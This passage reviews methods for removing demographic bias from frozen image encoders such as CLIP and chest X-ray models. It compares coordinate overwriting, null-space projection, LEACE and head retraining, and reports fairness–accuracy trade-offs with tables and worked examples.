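In the skin and stacked-image experiments, each shortcut took up its own part of the picture, whereas gender, race and age affect the whole face. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely an encoder spreads information about these attributes across its output. The paper used a version of CLIP that turns a photograph into 512 numbers, and FairFace, a dataset of face photographs with labels for gender, seven racial groups and nine age bands.

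The researchers were checking the assumptions behind SFID, an earlier debiasing method that overwrites coordinates. SFID trains a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to predict an attribute from the representation. It then replaces each of the 100 coordinates that help the forest most with that coordinate's average over the faces on which the forest was least confident. Like head retraining, SFID leaves the encoder frozen, but it has to identify which coordinates carry the attribute.

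### Overwriting 100 coordinates

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate forest for each attribute and compared the three lists of top 100 coordinates. Gender and race shared 37 coordinates, age and gender shared 31, and age and race shared 20. Eleven coordinates were on all three lists. Two random lists of 100 out of 512 would share about 20, so age and race overlap no more than expected by chance, while gender overlaps more than that with both. Even when the overlap is no larger than chance, overwriting the coordinates for one attribute also overwrites some of the best coordinates for another.

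The lists also change with the data. FACET is a dataset of photographs of people in 52 occupations, with its own gender labels. Its top 100 coordinates for gender include 40 of FairFace's top 100, and its top 50 include 24 of FairFace's top 50, where chance would give about 20 and 5. Part of the difference may be noise in the ranking. When many coordinates carry similar information, a forest ranks them almost arbitrarily, so two forests trained on different halves of FairFace might also produce different lists.

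The strongest evidence against SFID came from linear probes. A probe predicted gender with 94.7 percent accuracy from the original representation and 94.0 percent after SFID had overwritten 100 coordinates. Accuracy fell from 71.4 to 70.9 percent for race and from 60.2 to 59.6 percent for age. Guessing would give 14.3 percent for race and 11.1 percent for age. The other 412 coordinates were enough for the probes to reach nearly the same accuracy.

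### Removing directions by null-space projection

The alternative is to remove directions instead of coordinates. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this with iterative null-space projection:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation x.
2. Take the classifier's weights w and subtract the part of every representation that lies along them, which gives x − (x·w/w·w)w. The classifier now gives everybody the same score.
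3. Fit a new classifier to the projected representations and repeat, until the classifier does no better than guessing.

Zhao and colleagues' method, SPD, builds on this procedure and stops after removing a chosen number of directions. It then adds back a constant along the removed directions, taken from the average representation of the faces on which a random forest was least confident. The constant is the same for every face, so it adds no information about gender. The next table gives the accuracy of new linear probes after each removal.

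| Directions removed | Gender probe | Race probe | Age probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 1 for gender | 92.9% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 5 for gender | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| 10 for gender | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| 1 for race | 94.7% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| 5 for race | 94.7% | 27.5% | 59.9% |
| 10 for race | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| 1 for age | 94.7% | 71.5% | 60.2% |
| 5 for age | 94.0% | 69.6% | 30.0% |
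| 10 for age | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |

Removing one direction did almost nothing. Removing five made the target attribute much harder to predict and barely affected the other two. The effect of removing ten depended on the attribute. Removing ten gender directions left race and age accuracy intact, but removing ten age directions more than halved race accuracy and lowered gender accuracy to 55.5 percent, below its level after removing ten gender directions. Age accuracy was almost the same as after removing five. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the later directions mix the target attribute with other information, and they treat the number of directions removed as a setting that trades fairness against usefulness.

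The three-coordinate example shows why one round of projection is not enough and why later rounds can do harm. On balanced data, the gender probe has weights (0, 1, 2), while gender shifts the representation along d = (1, 1, 1). Projecting out the probe's weights turns d into (1, 0.4, −0.2) and the income direction u into (2, 0.8, −0.4), which lie on the same line. A linear head for income then reaches only 86.3 percent accuracy on examples where income and gender disagree, and a new classifier can still predict gender better than chance. A second round removes that line and all the income signal with it.

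Projecting out d, the difference between the average embeddings of men and women, removes gender completely in one step and leads to the attribute-free head. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), one projection along the difference in averages protected gender in word representations from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of null-space projection, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

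Making gender harder to predict did not make CLIP's decisions much fairer. In a test on FACET, CLIP assigned each photograph to the occupation whose text description matched it best. The average gap between men and women in how often CLIP chose an occupation was 11.6 points originally, 10.2 after SFID and 9.9 after SPD with five directions. SFID left gender almost fully predictable but did about as well as SPD, given standard deviations of 0.8 to 0.9 points. As with the chest X-rays, a probe's accuracy in predicting an attribute is a poor measure of how much a classifier uses it.

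Erasure can also reduce accuracy on the task. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find one gender direction in another version of CLIP, then removed it. On celebrity photographs, the divergence between the gender mix of the images CLIP retrieved and that of the dataset fell from 0.114 to 0.035. But the worst-group AUROC for hair colour also fell, from 0.755 to 0.629. A softer projection restored the AUROC to 0.752 but lost more than half of the improvement in the gender mix.

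### What LEACE guarantees

Null-space projection has no fixed stopping point, and its result depends on the classifier used in each round. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derive a one-step formula. They start from the theorem that linear classifiers can predict an attribute no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every group has the same average representation.

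A linear head's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation. So if men and women have the same average representation, every linear head gives them the same average score. With a convex loss, such as squared error or the log loss of logistic regression, varying the scores around that average cannot lower the expected loss below that of a constant score. The best linear classifier therefore gives everyone the same score.

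LEACE makes the averages equal in three steps. It whitens the representation, then projects out the directions along which the whitened values rise and fall with the attribute, and finally reverses the whitening. In symbols,

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − m),

where m is the average representation, W does the whitening, W⁺ reverses it, and P is the projection onto the directions to be erased. Among all linear maps, with or without an added constant, that equalise the averages, this one changes the representations least in mean squared distance. It removes at most one direction fewer than the attribute has groups, which is one for gender, six for FairFace's races and eight for its age bands. For comparison, ten directions of null-space projection still left gender accuracy at 59.3 percent.

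The theorem covers average scores and convex losses, but not the share of each group that gets a favourable decision, so it does not guarantee demographic parity after a cut-off. Suppose all the men have a value of 0 on some coordinate, half the women have +3 and the other half −3. The averages are equal, so the theorem applies, but a linear head with a cut-off at 1 would give a favourable prediction to half the women and none of the men. A non-linear probe that uses the absolute value would also separate men from women perfectly.

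He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the averages are also equal only on the data used to fit the formula. A linear probe must therefore fail on that data, so its failure there is not evidence that a probe would fail on new data.

### Erasing an attribute that goes with the label

He and colleagues study a more serious problem, which arises when the attribute and the task label are correlated. In the skewed data of the three-coordinate example, the difference between the averages for men and women includes income signal. After LEACE equalises the two averages, the best linear head has weights proportional to (0.70, −0.30, −1.30). Its accuracy is 55.9 percent where income and gender agree and 90.8 percent where they disagree. Overall accuracy on the skewed data is 59.4 percent, compared with 98.3 percent for the balanced head.

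Changing a person's gender still shifts this head's score 80 percent as much as changing their income does, and a woman now scores higher than a man with the same income. Men's higher incomes exactly offset this, so men and women have the same average score. Someone who knows a person's income could still use the representation to guess their gender.

He and colleagues prove that when groups have different class proportions, an eraser can equalise their average representations either overall or within each class, but doing both removes the linear signal for the task. Suppose men and women with the same income have the same average representation. If more men than women have high incomes, the overall averages for men and women still differ unless high and low earners also have the same average. In that case, a linear head has no income signal to use.

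The experiments used four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes from the celebrity photographs. After LEACE, the sensitive attribute could still be recovered from all four encoders' embeddings among people with the same task label. A standard check that ignores the task label understated this leakage more when the sensitive attribute and the task label were more strongly associated.

Their variant of LEACE equalises the averages within each task label. In the example, it would remove only d, which again leads to the attribute-free head. It needs both the task label and the attribute label for everyone in the fitting data. It was tested on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. There it recovered most of the linear accuracy that LEACE had lost, and its leakage was within a preset margin of LEACE's.

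All these erasers need attribute labels for fitting, but not for new people afterwards. When Shkabrii and colleagues tested *FairSplit* on the celebrity photographs with 30 percent of the gender labels missing, the demographic parity gap was 28.0 points, compared with 18.3 for complete labels and 52.8 for standard training. With 30 percent of the labels wrong, the improvement over standard training disappeared. Methods such as AFR and NeuronTune refit a head without group labels, although AFR uses some for tuning.

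### Reusing the representation

Unlike erasure, which aims to remove the attribute from the representation, head retraining leaves it there, so the bias can return when another head is trained. Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) give this risk in *FairNVT* as a reason to debias the representation as well as the predictions.

The direct test is to debias a representation, freeze it, and fit a new head without any fairness measures, as Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) do in *Deep Fair Learning*. They first train a small encoder and a head on top of frozen features. The loss penalizes the distance covariance between the representation and the sensitive attribute within each class. Distance covariance is zero only when two quantities are independent, so the penalty also covers non-linear dependence. They then discard the head and train a new one, with one hidden layer, for the same task using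 an ordinary loss.

The table shows the accuracy gap between the two groups within each class, combined across classes as a root mean square and averaged over 20 runs.

| Data and task | Sensitive attribute | Standard training | Debiased, original head | Debiased, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, wavy hair | Gender | 29.1 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Tweets, happy or sad | Dialect | 39.0 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
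| Biographies, occupation | Gender | 15.6 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Adult, income | Gender | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Bank, deposit | Age | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The new head kept more than 90 percent of the reduction in the gap when the original gap was large. There was little reduction to keep when the original gap was small, and on the bank data the new head's gap was slightly larger than after standard training. Replacing the head changed accuracy by at most 0.65 points, but the whole procedure lowered accuracy on wavy hair from 83.5 to 79.5 percent.

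Shi and colleagues also prove a limit on how unfair a later head can be. For two groups with population shares p and 1 − p, the difference in the head's average score is at most

M/(2p(1 − p)) × (distance covariance of attribute and representation),

where M limits the head's complexity. For groups of equal size the factor is 2M, and for a group that makes up 5 percent of the population it is about 10.5M, so the limit protects rare groups less. It applies to a particular family of smooth functions and not to the neural networks that served as new heads in the experiments.

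The new heads in that test predicted the same label as before. *FairSplit* reports a harder test, with a new task. The method trained a small projection on top of three frozen encoders to predict high cheekbones in the celebrity photographs, while separating out the coordinates that carried gender. A new linear head on the remaining coordinates then predicted whether a person was young, without using gender labels. The baseline is a projection of the same size without debiasing. Average precision measures task performance by summarising how well the head ranks people over all cut-offs. The equalized odds column is the sum of the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates.

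| Frozen encoder | Average precision | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 96.5 → 93.1 | 21.4 → 9.1 | 23.6 → 4.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 96.6 → 93.6 | 23.4 → 12.2 | 29.4 → 8.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 95.2 → 90.9 | 23.5 → 9.1 | 35.3 → 7.1 |

The benefit therefore carried over to a second task on the same photographs, but probes suggest it might not extend to deeper heads. For four tasks on frozen CLIP, a linear probe predicted gender from the remaining coordinates with a balanced accuracy of 50 to 64 percent (chance is 50), while a probe with two hidden layers reached 89 to 97 percent. On the Adult census data, the non-linear probe did about as well on the debiased coordinates (78.5 percent) as on the representation from standard training (79.1 percent). A new linear head can extract little gender information from such a representation, but a deeper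 head trained on skewed data could recover most of it.

Adding noise raises a similar problem. FairNVT trains a separate branch for the sensitive attribute and adds random noise to that branch's output before the classifier uses it. On the smile task, an attacker, again a small neural network, guessed gender from the combined representation with 52.1 percent accuracy. Averaging the noisy branch over 50 random draws for the same photograph raised the attacker's accuracy to 92.5 percent. Tang and colleagues caution against reusing their representation for other tasks.

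### The cost of removing everything

If a representation held no information about gender, every later head, however deep, would treat men and women alike on average, which would solve the reuse problem. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that such a representation limits accuracy when the groups have different base rates.

A group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and its rate of positive predictions. Adding up the two groups gives

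error rate of group 1 + error rate of group 2 ≥ difference in base rates − demographic parity gap.

When the parity gap is zero, this is the limit from the income example. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) add in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that at least one group then has an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates.

One of *FairSplit*'s tasks is to predict whether annotators labelled a celebrity attractive, and the base rates for men and women differ by 40 points. Suppose the rates were 68 and 28 percent. If a head on a gender-free representation gave positive predictions to 48 percent of each group, it would be wrong for at least 20 percent of each. At 68 percent, it could be perfect for one group but would be wrong for at least 40 percent of the other. More data or better training would not lower these minimums. *FairSplit* reduced the parity gap to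 18.3 points, so its error rates for men and women had to add up to at least 21.7 points. Standard training had a gap of 52.8 points, more than the difference in base rates, so this bound did not limit its accuracy.

The loss of average precision grows with the difference in base rates. In a controlled test on smiles, Shkabrii and colleagues resampled the photographs so that only this difference changed. The loss rose from 0.9 points at a difference of 5 to 6.7 points at a difference of 45.

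The bound applies to errors measured against the recorded labels. If those labels reflect past discrimination, or annotators' taste as in the attractiveness task, the intervention may be meant to depart from them. If the labels are accurate, as with a confirmed diagnosis, the extra errors harm patients. Removing the attribute only within each class, as Shi and colleagues' penalty and the LEACE variant are designed to do, avoids the bound because it allows a head that makes no errors.

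### For and against repairing only the head

Retraining only the head makes the most sense when one representation serves many tasks. Some of those tasks may legitimately need age or sex, and the CLIP results show how much other information erasure can remove along with its target. A new head leaves the other tasks unchanged and can be trained for the fairness measure that suits its own task, and a mistake in it affects only one classifier. An eraser fitted to skewed data can remove useful information for every later user, as the fall to 55.9 percent in the example shows. Erasure also gives limited protection, because it mostly stops linear heads from recovering the attribute, while small neural networks still recover it easily.

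One objection to retraining only the head is that later users must repair each new head themselves, on data that break the link between attribute and label, and they may not know that the problem exists. Another is that retraining the head does not protect privacy. When hospitals share representations instead of X-rays, as in the setting that He and colleagues study, the recipient gets everything the encoder recorded about the patient, whatever head the sender has trained.

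Some uses of a frozen encoder involve no trained classification head. For example, CLIP can retrieve photographs by comparing their representations directly with that of a text query. For captions that did not mention gender, SPD lowered a measure of gender skew among the retrieved photographs from 0.172 to 0.070. The share of correct first results stayed about the same, at 59.7 percent with SPD and 58.9 percent without it. SFID lowered the skew to 0.074, nearly as much as SPD, but the skew varied a great deal between runs.

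The choice of method therefore depends largely on who controls the later heads. A company that fits every head itself can correct each one and keep the full representation for tasks that need it. A provider that publishes representations for others to use cannot rely on them to correct their heads. Applying a linear eraser fitted within each class would at least protect those who use linear heads, provided that the provider has the labels to fit it and the later task resembles the one it was fitted for.

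## Which group gaps a new head can and cannot close

The choice of method also depends on what causes the group gap. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays, training more than 10,000 models. Methods that refit the head separately did best on average. DFR had a mean worst-group accuracy of 66.2 percent, compared with 59.9 for standard training and 64.5 for group DRO. Results varied widely between datasets, which Yang and colleagues attribute to four causes of group gaps.

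### Four causes of a gap

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label is the product of three factors: how strongly the task signal points to the label, how much more common the attribute value is among people with that label than among everybody, and the label's overall share. In the invented census table, 23.3 percent of people have high incomes. Men are 85.7 percent of high earners and 66.7 percent of everybody, so the second factor is 1.29 for men, and it is 0.43 for women. If we ignore schooling and occupation, multiplying the second factor by the overall share gives 30 percent for men and 10 percent for women, which are the true shares of high earners in each group.

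Yang and colleagues define the four causes as follows.

- **The attribute goes with the label.** In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear on water.
- **One class is rare.** In a set of clinical notes, the task is to predict which patients die, and few do.
- **One attribute value is rare.** In MIMIC-CXR, a collection of hospital chest X-rays, the smallest group supplies 2.6 percent of the images.
- **An attribute value is absent from training.** In Living17, the test photographs show varieties of animal that the training set lacks.

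Most real datasets combine several causes, so Yang and colleagues classified each dataset by its dominant cause. They then split the networks into encoder and head, and trained each part either with standard training or on rebalanced data. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, relative to standard training.

| Cause of the gap | Rebalancing the head | Rebalancing the encoder |
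|---|---|---|
| Attribute goes with the label | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Rare class | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Rare attribute value | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Absent attribute value | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Unless stated otherwise, the results are for data without attribute labels, where rebalancing can only equalise the classes. That alone would not make a rare attribute value more common, so the zero in the third row may be partly due to the missing labels.

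### Why the cause matters

Rebalancing corrects the odds that a head learns from skewed data, as in the census example, but a group can be rare without skewing those odds. If women were 5 percent of the sample but as likely as men to have high incomes, gender would not help to predict income, yet a head could still be much less accurate for women. In the three-coordinate example with this mix, a least-squares head with an intercept correctly classifies 98 to 99 percent of men in each income class but only 56.2 percent of high-income women, because the women's representations lie far from the men's and the fitted cut-off suits the men. Training the head on balanced data raises its accuracy for high-income women to 91.2 percent.

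Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, prove a limit on how much changing the mix can help. They measure the separation between two groups with the same label by total variation distance, which is 0 when their representations have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. If this distance is at most ε for each label, refitting the head on another mix changes a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. With ε = 0.02 and no change in overall accuracy, the limit is four percentage points. In the three-coordinate example, the distance is 0.92, which is too large for the bound to rule out any change.

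The bound also holds only if the groups have the same share of each class. Suppose 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of another, equally large group are ill. A head that labels everybody ill and a head that labels everybody healthy are both right half the time overall, but switching from one to the other changes each group's accuracy by 80 points, even if ε is zero.

No head can close the gap that arises when the encoder separates the classes poorly within one group. Suppose income shifted women's representations by only a quarter of u, the class direction. Even a linear head fitted to women alone, with unlimited data, would classify only 71.2 percent of them correctly, while a head fitted to men would classify 98.7 percent of men correctly. Reweighting the women can move the boundary between their two classes, but the classes would still overlap.

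*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compares an encoder that has the task signal with one that lacks it. The method edits training images so that a shortcut no longer matches the label, for example by swapping the background, and then retrains either the whole network or only the head. With an encoder that started from ImageNet weights, worst-group accuracy on bird photographs with a misleading background and a misleading watermark was 66.5 percent after standard training, 95.7 percent after retraining only the head, and 98.2 percent after retraining the whole network.

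The second test was to classify images of cats and dogs that contained four artificial shortcuts, each matching the label in 95 percent of training images. A network trained from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of zero. Retraining the whole network on edited images raised this to 71.3 percent, but a new head on the frozen encoder reached only 19.0 percent.

### Prototypes in place of a linear head

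The finding that a new head doesn't help with rare or absent attribute values no longer holds for every kind of head. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, To, Wilson and colleagues (2025) froze the encoder and replaced the linear layer with 15 small classifiers. Each classifier learns one point per class, called a prototype, and favours the class whose prototype is nearest to the input's representation. The final prediction averages the classifiers' probabilities.

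The training fits each classifier to a different class-balanced sample and adds a penalty when prototypes of the same class point in the same direction, so that the classifiers rely on different features. With two classes, each classifier has a flat boundary, like a linear head, but the boundary of the average of 15 classifiers can curve. The table gives worst-group accuracy without group labels, for an ordinary encoder and for one trained longer with more varied images. NICO++ and ImageNetBG are image datasets whose test data contain unseen combinations or backgrounds.

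| Encoder and head | MultiNLI | NICO++ | ImageNetBG | Living17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder, original head | 66.4% | 35.0% | 76.8% | 48.0% |
| Ordinary encoder, prototypes | 69.3% | 50.0% | 87.9% | 54.0% |
| Better-trained encoder, original head | 66.5% | 33.3% | 86.4% | 53.3% |
| Better-trained encoder, prototypes | 70.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 63.0% |

Living17 is the best evidence against the 2023 pattern, with a gain of almost 10 points on the better encoder. On ImageNetBG, longer training alone closed most of the gap, and the prototypes added 1.7 points. The NICO++ result was exactly 50.0 percent in every run, which suggests that the worst group has only a few test images.

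An ensemble of linear heads did about as well as DFR, so averaging many heads does not explain the gain from varied prototypes. To et al. have no theory for why varied prototypes help.

Better encoders can also improve the results of older methods. On MultiNLI, where Yang and colleagues say the problem is a rare attribute value, DFR with group labels reached 63.8 percent worst-group accuracy in their benchmark and 74.7 percent in the original experiments. Part of what looked like a limit of retraining the head on this dataset was therefore due to the encoder.

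### Several shortcuts at once

Balancing one attribute can make a network rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to test this. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The images contain two shortcuts, a city or country background and an object beside the car, such as a fireplug or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car type in 95 percent of images, independently of each other, so neither matches in 0.25 percent.

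The next table shows the accuracy on each kind of image, calculated as the average accuracy minus the reported gap. DFR had labels for one shortcut or both.

| Method | Average, weighted as in training | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| DFR, background labels | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
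| DFR, object labels | 97.4% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| DFR, both labels | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |
| Ensemble of last layers | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

With labels for the background only, DFR did better on images with a misleading background and worse on images with a misleading object. With labels for the object only, the reverse happened. The harm was much larger when the whole network was trained. Training it on data subsampled by background alone lowered accuracy on images with a misleading object to 56.2 percent. Freezing the encoder therefore limits how far the model can shift its reliance to the other shortcut.

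In the paper, DFR with both labels had smaller gaps than standard training, partly because its average accuracy fell by eight points. Accuracy fell on every kind of image except those where both shortcuts mislead.

Alavi derives when stopping a head from relying on one shortcut hurts a group. In a simple linear model, the task signal and each shortcut add to the score the log odds that they match the label, with a minus sign for a shortcut that misleads. Suppose the task signal matches in 80 percent of training examples (1.39), the background in 95 percent (2.94) and the object in 90 percent (2.20). When only the object misleads, the score for the correct label is 1.39 + 2.94 − 2.20 = 2.13, and the head is right. If the head ignores the background, which had offset the misleading object, the score falls to 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, and the head is wrong.

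When both shortcuts mislead, the score rises from −3.75 to −0.81, which is still wrong. Alavi proves that in this model, covering more shortcuts in training never hurts the worst group, but it can hurt other groups. The bird photographs showed the same pattern. When the training covered only the background, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5 to 93.4 percent, while accuracy on images where only the watermark misled fell from 97.3 to 93.5 percent.

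Li and colleagues' ensemble, in the last row of the table, uses training images edited in one way per shortcut. It fits a separate last layer to each kind of edited image and one to the originals. A small classifier predicts which kind of edit an image most resembles, and its prediction sets each layer's weight. The method requires knowing which shortcuts exist but doesn't require shortcut labels.

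On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues also trained the encoder, so the 90.8 percent result does not come from a new head alone. On ImageNet they did freeze a ResNet-50. They had found that ImageNet networks use a watermark in Chinese characters to predict the cardboard box class, because many training photographs of boxes carry one. Adding a watermark to every test image lowered accuracy by 25.4 points with the ordinary head and by 6.2 with the ensemble. Averaging the heads without the classifier that weights them gave a drop of 17.8, so much of the improvement came from the weighting. Repainting the test images in another style, which removes their usual texture, still lowered the ensemble's accuracy by about 61 points, compared with 69 for the ordinary head. These heads therefore could not correct most of the reliance on texture.

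### Demographic groups in chest X-rays

Yang and colleagues tested DFR on two large chest X-ray datasets, predicting whether an image shows any disease, and got opposite results. On CheXpert, where some classes and some groups are rare, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7 to 75.8 percent. On MIMIC-CXR, where the only imbalance they found was in attribute values, worst-group accuracy fell from 68.6 to 67.1 percent.

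The CheXpert gain is less impressive because To and colleagues reached 75.6 percent on that dataset with the original head, just by training longer with more varied images. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower worst-case precision (precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct). The skin-lesion study showed a similar trade-off, with fewer missed cancers but more false alarms.

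For sex and race, later tests support the 2023 finding that retraining the head on rebalanced data does little to help when an attribute value is rare. Alloula and colleagues refitted the last layer on fixed-size datasets in which one group's share ran from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. For a network that detects fluid around the lungs, accuracy on older patients was the same whether all or none of the refitting images came from older patients. In their tests of two chest X-ray foundation models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, balancing by gender or race had little effect, but balancing by imaging procedure or by view (from the front or the side) raised average group accuracy by about three points.

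The separation between groups in the representation predicted this order. Groups were furthest apart by view, then by age, ethnicity and gender. The 2023 finding of zero gain for rare attribute values therefore does not always hold, because a new head benefits from balanced data when the rare group is separate from the others. Where the groups overlap, the head can do well on patients whose group was absent from the refitting data.

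A more powerful head does not close group gaps by itself. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) fitted three heads to the frozen Rad-DINO encoder, using 332,249 MIMIC-CXR images and eight diagnostic labels. One head was linear, one had a hidden layer, and one used attention to combine features from four encoder layers. They trained all three with an ordinary loss, without balancing the groups.

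| | Linear | Hidden layer | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for pneumonia | 0.791 | 0.812 | 0.855 |
| AUROC for collapsed lung | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.940 |
| AUROC of a probe for Black patients | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.946 |

Attention was the most accurate on all eight labels, but it consistently shrank the gaps only between groups defined by imaging view. Gaps by race shrank for lung lesions but grew for pneumonia. The gaps were among the largest when attention drew only on early layers, which encoded race most weakly, so strong encoding of race did not go with large gaps. These comparisons cover one dataset and one encoder.

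In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) found larger benefits from a new head. They took 1,024 features per image from a frozen DenseNet-121, compressed them with principal components and trained XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, to classify four conditions. Before retraining, the gaps in average precision were 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race. A logistic head narrowed the sex and age gaps but did less for race. XGBoost narrowed all three, most of all when training also selected images on which the model was uncertain, and the benefit carried over from CheXpert to MIMIC.

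Part of the racial gap in average precision may come from differences in how common the disease is. A head that guesses at random has an average precision equal to the disease's prevalence, and an enlarged heart appeared in 18.3 percent of the Black patients' images but 11.5 percent of the White patients'.

After Mottez and colleagues retrained a model's last layer, the share of women with fluid around the lungs whom the model missed fell from 15.9 to 14.9 percent for White patients and from 15.4 to 14.3 percent for Black patients, but rose from 13.6 to 13.9 percent for Asian patients. The largest gap between groups fell from 2.3 to 1.0 percentage points. They had chosen cut-offs intended to miss fewer than 5 percent, so the miss rate was far above target for every group. They caution that retraining the last layer may not be enough to remove shortcuts.

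Other researchers change the encoder as well. In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each weight contributes to bias and to accuracy, use those estimates to fine-tune the encoder on a small group-balanced dataset, and then retrain the head. They report smaller gaps and competitive accuracy on four skin and two chest X-ray datasets. In *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Sun, Li and Sun (2026) retrain the encoder to reduce its dependence on age, sex and ethnicity. On 34,809 CheXpert test images, their measure of demographic structure was 59 percent lower than with standard training, with a slight loss of AUC. Given Gupta and colleagues' findings on race and early layers, this drop alone is weak evidence that the gaps in diagnosis have narrowed.
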